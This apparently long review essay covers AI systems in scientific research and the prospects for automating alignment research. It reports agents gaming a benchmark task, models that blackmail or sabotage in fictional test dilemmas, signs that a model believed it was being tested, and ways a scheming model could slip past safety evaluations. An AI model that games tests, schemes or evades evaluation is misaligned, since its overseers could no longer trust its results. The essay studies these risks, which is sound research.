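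The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first will on average produce √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is 70%. The models showed no bias towards their own ideas, but all five underestimated the size of large changes. GPT-6 Astra intended one idea to be harmful, and Opus 5.5 predicted it would cause a large loss, but it produced a large improvement.

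These experiments took at most 15 minutes each, so there was little need to predict them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used 1,173 experiments from longer projects, in which a model or a person had up to 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between experiments. Random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

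In the same study, Opus 5.5 was better than the human experts at *choosing* experiments. It matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the compute, though the margin is uncertain. An agent can evidently do well with mediocre predictions if it can run experiments and learn from them.

Much of the 2026 work on prediction aims to improve such agents rather than replace them:

- Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a model choose which of an agent's ideas to run. This raised the agent's average score on a research benchmark from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first.
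- Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, report that an agent settled on a solution six times as fast with a predictor that was right on 61.5% of pairs.
- *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) found that a predictor that was right on only 56% of pairs *lowered* the final scores of all three agents tested. A predictor trained on real results was right on 79% of pairs, or 71.5% when neither program had appeared in its training.

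An agent builds each experiment on earlier choices, so a bad prediction can mislead it for a long time. The three studies used different agents and tasks, so they don't show how accurate a predictor has to be to help.

### How far to trust the confidence

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more accurate when they are more confident, using 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' predictions when they rated a result as predictable, but it couldn't use the models' confidence to decide which of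 their predictions to act on. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

*Predictive Credit* (2026) also found overconfidence. Models gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, but did so in 33 of 59 cases (56%).

Models do better on some other questions. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, which is a different question from whether the drugs work. The models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, and 75% of the trials were completed. Three of the four clearly beat a forecaster who gave every trial the average completion rate.

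### What the training data leave out

Like Co-Scientist, a model trained on papers has few negative results to learn from. Most of its examples pair a method that worked with an older method it beat. Wen and colleagues reduced one resulting bias by describing each older method from its own paper rather than from a competing paper's brief summary, but they couldn't add failures that nobody had written up. The missing failures may partly explain why accuracy fell from 77% on published pairs to 64% on unpublished ones, although the second sample was small and covered only ways of prompting language models.

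Mule and colleagues found a similar drop. Their small trained model also scored 77%, but on test ideas from the same years and field (language processing) as its training ideas. It was right 85% of the time when the newer idea had won and 70% when the older one had. On more recent results from other fields, their best trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Their trained models did better on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, scoring 67%.

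These predictors also need somebody to supply the options. A comparison between two methods doesn't show whether both are poor or whether a third would be better. And because the result being predicted is nearly always a benchmark score, the prediction is only as useful as the benchmark. If a method scores well by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark and nobody notices, the training data counts it as a winner.

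### Predicting alignment failures

Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts included at most 12 pairs on alignment, one of its five topics. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much larger test. It concerns the known problem that training a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, can make it misbehave in many other ways. Developers usually discover this by testing the model afterwards. The paper's forecaster instead gets a description of the model, the training data and a type of failure, such as deception, and estimates the probability that the training will make that failure more common.

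The researchers trained 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 types of failure, which gave them more than 5,000 questions. They tested forecasters on the five most capable models, using datasets that the forecasters hadn't seen in training.

Leading language models did poorly when simply asked how likely a training run was to cause a particular failure. The best gave a higher probability to a case where the failure occurred than to one where it didn't about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A purpose-built forecaster did so 80% of the time. It uses a language model to read the training data and score how consistently the data encourages the failure and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those scores with how often that type of failure occurred in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand.

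The formula matters mostly for calibration. Chen and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure became more common, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The purpose-built forecaster scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers but not the formula, ranked the cases almost as well, but its score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast.

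Chen and colleagues predicted changes in a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ from how it behaves in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended audits with Petri the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, the best method from Anthropic's agents for reducing deception did much better on benchmarks than in audits. Chen and colleagues also studied only small datasets, one kind of training, and failures that somebody had already named and written questions for.

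The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested whether models could work out which experiments an alignment paper needs. It gave models the main finding of each of four papers and asked for up to 64 follow-up experiments. Between them, the models proposed all eight of one paper's hidden experiments, but only two of seven for another. Four papers are a very small sample, and a good proposal may differ from the experiments in the paper. The models also didn't have to predict any results, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could tell a promising alignment idea from a poor one.

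## What separates the reliable cases from the unreliable ones

The systems described so far differ in how much they do alone, what they work on and who checks them:

| System | Who chose the question | Who checked the result | Share of claims upheld | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Biologists | CASP's assessors, crystallographers | 90% of its most confident residues were within 2 Å | Crystallographers (its own scores flag many) |
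| DeepMind's hurricane model | Forecasters | US National Hurricane Center | Beat the official track forecasts in 8 of 10 comparisons | The Center |
| GNoME | DeepMind's researchers | Outside chemists, for a few compounds | No figure exists | Outside chemists |
| A-Lab | Berkeley researchers | Outside chemists, then the A-Lab team | 36 of 40 identifications (team's recheck); no new materials (critics) | Outside chemists |
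| AI Scientist, second version | The system, within a broad topic | Workshop reviewers, rival developers | Code reproduced the score in 5 of 12 papers | Outside researchers |
| Co-Scientist | Scientists | Collaborating laboratories | 6 of 11 single drugs worked on cells | The same laboratories |
| Robin | FutureHouse's researchers | The same researchers | About 3 of 20 treatments | The same researchers, outside scientists |
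| Kosmos | Scientists | Scientists working for its developer | 81 of 102 statements | The same scientists |
| OpenAI's October mathematics | OpenAI's staff | Lean for about 45% of papers, readers for the rest | No figure exists (3 of 722 papers withdrawn) | Not reported |
| Anthropic's agents, April | Researchers | The same researchers | Best method worked on 2 of 2 new tasks | The same researchers |
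| Anthropic's agents, August | Researchers | The same researchers, with hidden tests | 10 of 10 winning methods beat the original model | Claude monitors, the same researchers |
| Predictor of AI research results | Researchers | Comparison with real results | 77% of published pairs, 64% of unpublished ones | The same researchers |

You can't rank the systems by the fourth column, because it counts different things. A success rate of six out of 11 is good for drugs but would be bad for proofs.

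Four factors could explain why some records are better than others: how autonomous the system is, how good the outside check is, how narrow the task is, and how much people select results before publishing them. These factors tend to occur together. AlphaFold is a narrow tool with a strict outside check, and people decide how to use it, so its success fits three of the explanations equally well. Comparisons that hold some of these factors fixed are more useful.

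### Autonomy

Autonomy does not seem to be the main problem, because the same model can succeed at one autonomous project and fail at another. Claude Opus 4.8 ran Anthropic's August experiment, in which agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model two open-ended research questions, and it failed at both.

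Each question came from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. It had computing power, $3,000 for model fees and six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would any submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their proposed directions were close to those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model fees. AI reviewers looked at the drafts dozens of times and never recommended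 acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

In August, Anthropic's agents could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best-scoring one. Anthropic had suggested in April that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. That is plausible when a computer can score every idea. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score, so they had to judge which results were worth pursuing.

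Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. NeurIPS also rejects most papers by people. The August agents also had easier conditions because they worked in teams and each training run took half an hour. Still, the model and its freedom to act were similar in both studies, so neither can explain most of the difference.

Within materials science, we can compare systems with different levels of autonomy. GNoME only predicts crystals, while A-Lab also makes and identifies them. Chemists disputed the claims made for both, partly because both relied on calculations that assume perfectly ordered atoms. A-Lab also made mistakes in reading X-ray patterns, so automating more steps added another source of error. Nobody knows which system has the higher error rate, because most of GNoME's crystals remain untested.

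### The outside check

OpenAI's October release allows a comparison of papers with and without an outside check, since one model wrote all 722 manuscripts and only about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had code. This is weak evidence for the check, because all three withdrawals trace back to one sign error, and a single error in a random paper would fall among the 55% without code more often than not. The better argument for the proof checker is that it rejects any proof that a sign error breaks.

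AI-written proofs in ordinary language have often been wrong. First Proof was a set of ten research problems for AI systems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and most assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten. Lean doesn't explain the whole difference, because the August model was newer and OpenAI chose which results to announce. But anyone can check the August proofs by running Lean, while checking the First Proof solutions took experts.

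A check only covers what it tests, so a proof can pass in Lean without its result being new. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. One of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. The AI system and the experts who assessed its output settled 13 of them, but the answers to eight were already in the literature. A-Lab's "novel" compounds had the same problem, which an X-ray machine can't detect either.

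Anthropic's two experiments also differ in their checks. In April, some agents gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. In August, Chen and colleagues added tests that the agents couldn't see, and all ten winning methods beat the original model on them. The agents' model, the tasks and the rules had also changed, so the hidden tests may not explain the better result, but they make it more credible because they measure how much of the improvement carries over to tests the agents weren't trying to beat.

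### Narrow tasks

Kosmos allows a fairly clean test of whether narrower tasks are more reliable, because one system wrote all the statements. Scientists upheld 47 of its 55 statements about data analysis but only 11 of its 19 interpretations. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 50. Some of the gap may come from how the statements were checked, since rerunning an analysis usually gives a definite answer, while two good scientists can disagree about what a result means.

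Narrow tasks are usually easier to check, but in two cases reliability depended more on how well the results were checked than on the breadth of the task. The models with data leakage often had very narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a country would have a civil war, but they were unreliable because the researchers had tested them badly. OpenAI's October problems came from many branches of mathematics, yet readers can trust the proofs that passed Lean.

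However, a strict check doesn't make a system accurate. CASP's blind trials were as strict for RNA as for proteins, but almost all the RNA predictions were poor. Thanks to the trials, biologists knew not to rely on those predictions.

### Selection before publication

People usually decide which results to publish, and this can make a system look more reliable than it is. OpenAI disclosed that for some First Proof problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". The ten August results cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. In October, the company gave the total, about 4,000 problems.

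Suppose an agent produces 100 results and 30 are right. If its developers keep 80% of the right results and 20% of the wrong ones, they will publish 24 right and 14 wrong, so 63% of the published claims will be right. If they can't tell right from wrong, about 30% will be right, however few they publish. If they use a proof checker to select the results, all the published claims will be right.

Selection is therefore a kind of check, and it is limited by how well the people or programs doing it can recognise good work. Sakana's team picked the most promising outputs at every stage, but only one of its three papers scored above the workshop's threshold. Selection also hides the agent's own accuracy, because a reader who sees that 63% of the published claims survived can't tell that the agent was right only 30% of the time.

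The quality of the outside check fits more of the record than the other three explanations, though a dozen famous cases can't prove it. Autonomy matters too, mainly because it leaves fewer chances to check. People using a predictive tool look at each answer before acting on it, but an agent may build ten more steps on a wrong answer before anyone looks.

### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab combined both uses of AI in a project to design proteins that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Language-model agents planned the project, predictive tools evaluated the designs, and people tested the results. James Zou of Stanford, John Pak of the research institute Biohub and their colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025.

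A person gives the problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which decides what other expertise it needs. For this project it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Another agent looks for mistakes. The agents discuss the problem in meetings, and people can read the transcripts and step in. According to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), the agents also asked for particular software, which the researchers gave them.

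The agents decided to design *nanobodies*, small fragments of antibodies, because smaller molecules are easier to model. They started from four existing nanobodies and looked for mutations that would improve them. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, describe the procedure:

1. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, estimates which mutations are plausible and likely to leave the protein stable.
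2. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins, predicts how each promising mutant fits against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, an older modelling program, refines the structure and estimates how strongly the two proteins bind.
4. A weighted score combines the three results and ranks the mutants, and the best ones go through further rounds of mutation.

This took a few days and produced 92 designs. Bacteria made more than 90% of them as soluble proteins, which suggests that the mutations hadn't ruined the nanobodies' structure. Two gained the ability to bind recent variants. One bound both JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original virus. The other bound JN.1, which its parent couldn't do. Kim and colleagues note that researchers still have to find out how well the nanobodies neutralise the virus and whether they are safe.

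Two successes in 92 is about 2%. This would be a poor rate for expensive experiments, but Pak's laboratory could test the whole batch. If it had tested only ten designs chosen at random, it would have had about a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two.

It is hard to tell how much of the success to credit to the agents. They chose the approach and wrote most of the code, but the predictive tools did the scoring, and people had improved existing nanobodies in similar ways before. A fair test would give the same tools to a human team and also try random mutations of the same four nanobodies.

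Biohub's article *With no need for sleep or food* reports that people contributed only about 1% of the words in the agents' conversations. This figure understates the human role, because people also chose the problem and did all the laboratory work. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), Pak said that the agents don't know what equipment a laboratory has, so scientists have to choose among the agents' recommendations. Kyle Swanson, who led the study, said the agents were "too agreeable with each other".

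Zou considers the AI critic essential and says it reduced invented claims. But an AI critic may miss the same errors as the other agents, while a laboratory binding test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Pak's group ran the tests and co-wrote the paper, so another laboratory should repeat the tests.

### Will newer agents be more reliable?

Optimists about research agents can reply that the technology is young and that old failures are a poor guide to how agents will perform in 2027. There is good evidence for this. The first AI Scientist often failed to get its code working and left a placeholder in place of one paper's conclusions, whereas the agents in the 2026 shadow evaluations completed all the engineering themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, which may well do better.

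However, better agents may make fewer errors but ones that are harder to see. Recognising that an experiment was too small to support its conclusion takes more expertise than noticing that a conclusion is missing. Anthropic warns that agents' ideas could eventually become so hard for people to verify that they amount to an "alien science".

Suppose 20% of an agent's claims are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so 2% of its claims are undetected errors. A newer agent is wrong 5% of the time, but reviewers catch only 40% of its errors. Undetected errors then make up 3% of its claims, although it makes a quarter as many errors as the older agent.

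A reviewer who reads only the paper may catch a smaller share of errors as agents learn to write more convincingly, though nobody has shown that this is happening. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so those errors were not especially well hidden. The risk doesn't apply to checks such as a proof kernel or a binding test, because the quality of the writing doesn't affect their results.

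### Does AI narrow research?

Some parts of science have better checks and more data than others. If AI works best in those parts, scientists may crowd into them and neglect the rest.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) looked for this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. It used one language model to identify papers that had used AI, and another to represent each paper as a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. It then measured the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to its outermost point.

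Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which suggests that researchers engaged less with each other's work. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't, so AI may be good for a scientist's career even if it narrows the field.

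Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but the 4.63% figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers. It doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Any group of papers that share a method might cover less ground than the rest. The researchers found that AI use was concentrated where data are abundant, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

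Other studies have found mixed results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that in most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among those that didn't. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited, though this depended heavily on how researchers used it. Both findings could be true, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way while addressing a popular topic.

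Those studies mostly concern AI as a tool. Tang and Yang (2026) tested agents in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generating 219,655 research ideas with five agent designs, including versions of the AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. Each idea started from five published papers. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas, and about a fifth closer to their starting papers than later human work was. They were less spread out in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics.

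Ideas from different models were also closer together than human papers, which suggests that the similarity doesn't come only from each model phrasing all its ideas alike. Four of the five models were small ones that anyone can download, so leading models might do better, although the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the most concentrated ideas.

AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, drawing biologists towards less familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues explain the difference with a simple ratio:

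r = chance of success with the tool / chance of success without it

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a well-studied protein and from 5% to 20% for an obscure one. The chance rises by a factor of 1.2 for the first and 4 for the second, so the obscure protein becomes relatively more attractive. A tool that helps most with well-studied proteins has the opposite effect. AlphaFold makes predictions for proteins that nobody has studied, and many of those predictions are confident. But a scientist who has to train a new model needs to work where there is already enough data.

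## What carries over to alignment research

The record of AI in science should carry over more to alignment research where results are easier to check. A computer can settle some alignment questions in minutes, but nobody yet knows how to settle others.

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score has improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they ask whether an experiment or proof is sound and whether an explanation predicts anything new. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will give them the answer in time. Alignment research has some of each:

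| Task | How people can check the result | Closest case in science |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a benchmark score | Run the benchmark, then run tests the researcher couldn't see | Self-driving laboratories that raise a reaction's yield |
| Explaining what happens inside a model | Change the model's internals and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted | A-Lab's reading of X-ray patterns, Kosmos's interpretations |
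| Judging whether a model that passes its tests is safe to deploy | Argue about the evidence, or deploy the model and find out | Deciding from cell experiments alone that a drug is safe for patients |

### Improving a benchmark score

Alignment researchers want models that behave well even in situations their benchmarks don't cover, so a higher score isn't enough, whereas a chemist who raises a reaction's yield to 90% has what they wanted. Anthropic's agents raised scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour, which the company chose partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. Anthropic notes that even its separate audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

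A score can improve a great deal while the behaviour it is meant to measure hardly changes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar generated dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3%, and about three times as much of this data reduced it to 1%.

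Training on dilemmas very close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

A different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of it, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it had the best overall result in the audits. So some alignment training does carry over to new situations, but the researchers needed a second test, very unlike the first, to tell which training did.

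The problem persists in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that tries 150 methods against a benchmark may well find a narrow fix before a general one.

### Explaining a model's internals

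A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called *activations*, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it.

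A close reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true. The training doesn't directly reward accuracy, and the two copies could settle on wording whose meaning differs from what a human reader would assume. A-Lab's diffraction patterns raised the same problem, because a good fit showed that an identification could be right but didn't rule out the alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared their findings with other methods. They also had agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so there was a known answer to find. Agents given the descriptions did better than those without them.

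Researchers who study a model have a big advantage over chemists and biologists because they can change any number inside it and rerun the experiment within seconds. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks automating their work should be about as feasible as automating biology or physics. But Kosmos's poor record on interpretation suggests that such automation may not be very feasible yet.

Human researchers have also been moving towards questions with clearer feedback. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later.

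### Judging whether a model is safe

Somebody eventually has to decide from all the scores and explanations whether to deploy the model. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

One plan would have today's agents help assess the next generation, which would then help assess the one after that. Each assessment would estimate the probability that the new model isn't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). Making this estimate involves *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much one can infer from an honesty test result about a more capable model in the real world. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a weakness.

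Scientists often make mistaken judgments and later correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because they might discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only after a dangerous model has been deployed.

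People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that an agent's mistakes will be harder to find, mainly because developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 arithmetic errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 unrepresentative experiments, of which they catch 20%. Training then removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, which leaves 10 arithmetic errors and 80 unrepresentative experiments:

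| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the work | 200 | 90 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 110 | 25 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 90 | 65 |

The work has improved, but reviewers' confidence in it is likely to grow faster than it should, because the number of errors they see has fallen by 77% while the number they miss has fallen by only 28%.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the model taking the test could see the name. A human reviewer might not think to look for that. Anthropic's agents have already gamed their April task in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Agents could eventually produce more research than people have time to read, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

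So far, there is little direct evidence that agents' errors are unusually well hidden, and the errors in the shadow evaluations weren't. But hidden errors are hard to count, so Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team tell an agent to plant errors in a set of papers while a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. That would at least show which types of error the second team misses.

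### Ten reassuring studies

Their other main worry is evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Agents carry out ten studies, and all ten conclude that the model is safe. Each study would always pass a safe model and has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous one.

If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a dangerous model is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But perhaps every study assumes that a scheming model would reveal its plans in its written reasoning, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. Then all ten miss the danger together, and after ten clean results the chance that the model is dangerous is:

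0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4%

| Source of each study's 10% risk | Chance that all ten miss a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| About half from one shared flaw | 5% | 1.2% |
| Entirely one shared flaw | 10% | 2.4% |
| *A single study* | *10%* | *2.4%* |

If all ten studies share one flaw, nine of them add no evidence beyond the first. A developer who treated the ten as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about a billion, even though each study's reported reliability was accurate.

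Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training. Robin's repeated analyses and A-Lab's 100 neural networks had this weakness on a small scale. Lean's users reduce it by checking a proof with kernels that different programmers wrote. The equivalent in alignment would be studies that use different methods, models and assumptions, though models from different companies still learn from much of the same text.

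Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone. People would have fewer results to combine, but they would have to trust the first agent's choice of what to keep.

### The case for agents

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that people can leave the hardest part of the problem, aligning a superintelligence, to AI. He thinks they only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could still understand its work, because it would be working at a human level in their own field. If people could eventually have solved the problem themselves, such a model could solve it too.

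Carlsmith adds that time may be short. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models while safety research depends on a small number of people, the safety research may not keep up. He thinks automation has a real chance of working, under three conditions:

- People can evaluate the research well enough, including the parts that no experiment or proof can test.
- The AI systems aren't scheming, or people can get sound work out of them even if they are.
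- The project has enough time, data, computing power and staff.

To meet the first condition, he would automate the testable research and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether an AI system helps those people spot the mistakes.

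These are good experiments, but they only test a method on questions somebody can already answer. People would have to assume that it works equally well on questions nobody can answer, and that assumption is itself a judgement that is hard to supervise. Carlsmith accepts that deciding whether a model is safe is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building a good automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances.

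A reader commenting on Leike's post raises a harder objection, that people can't reserve judgement for themselves as a separate step because an agent uses it constantly, for instance when it decides what to plot or which odd pattern to mention. Nobody can check all of those decisions. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would catch flukes but not a mistake that every copy makes. He also acknowledges that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

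Some of Leike's optimism comes from how much better models behaved by the end of 2025. He writes that misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Kutasov and colleagues, including Leike, later explained that Sonnet 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The overall improvement was probably real, since it also appeared in audits and in later models, but Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate was weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

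Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger also considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

### The case for a predictor

Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would avoid some of these problems by design. It would be trained to explain data rather than to win a reviewer's approval, so its errors shouldn't concentrate where reviewers are weakest. It should also cope better with shared flaws, because it would weigh several theories at once.

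Suppose it gives an 80% probability to the theory that a model is honest and 20% to the theory that the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. An honest model would pass every honesty test, and the other would pass 99% of them. After ten passes, the probability of the second theory is:

0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.8 × 1) = 18.4%

Ten passed tests would barely change the probabilities that a good predictor assigns to the two theories. It would also favour an experiment for which the theories predict different results, such as one where the model cannot tell that it is being tested.

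The argument of Bowkis and colleagues also applies to predictors, because a predictor still has to learn from data. They consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn what makes models honest. Such a predictor can be no better than the tests. If a test misses four dishonest models out of ten, a predictor that forecasts its results perfectly will miss the same four. Existing models that predict research results have the same limitation.

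Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would partly avoid this problem because it wouldn't need anyone to label models as honest. It would treat "this model passed an honesty test" as a fact to explain and "this model is honest" as one of several possible explanations. But when two explanations fit the data equally well, the result depends on how likely each was to begin with. In their design, every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability. If "behaves well only when it suspects a test" takes ten more bits to describe than "is honest", it starts out 1,024 times less likely, and the predictor starts out almost certain that the model is honest. Nobody can check against known cases whether that starting point is reasonable.

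### Why AlphaFold is a weak precedent

AlphaFold, the precedent that Bengio and colleagues cite, shows that science can advance without agents, but it is much weaker evidence that a predictor would work for alignment.

AlphaFold answers one kind of question, and it had a large archive of measured structures to learn from and blind trials to test it.

An equivalent archive for alignment would list thousands of highly capable models and record whether each one was safe once it could do serious harm. No such archive exists, and nobody could build one safely. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good research and few experts to judge new work.

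Even in structural biology, predictions were poor where data were scarce, as with RNA. A question about a new, more capable AI model may resemble past examples less than a new RNA molecule does.

Scientist AI would learn from everything people have written and measured, so it could supplement alignment data with what it knows about computing, psychology and deception in other settings. That might be enough, but AlphaFold's record isn't evidence that it would be, because AlphaFold had plenty of direct examples of what it had to predict.

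Researchers can build a small substitute for the missing archive by deliberately training flaws into models, as in the audit benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. They could then train and test both agents and predictors on these models, checking their answers against the known flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training.

### Honest errors and deliberate deception

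Almost all the failures in the scientific record are honest mistakes, such as A-Lab's misreading of its diffraction patterns. Carlsmith makes a similar point about human science, where methods of review have rarely had to withstand deliberate sabotage by the reviewers' colleagues.

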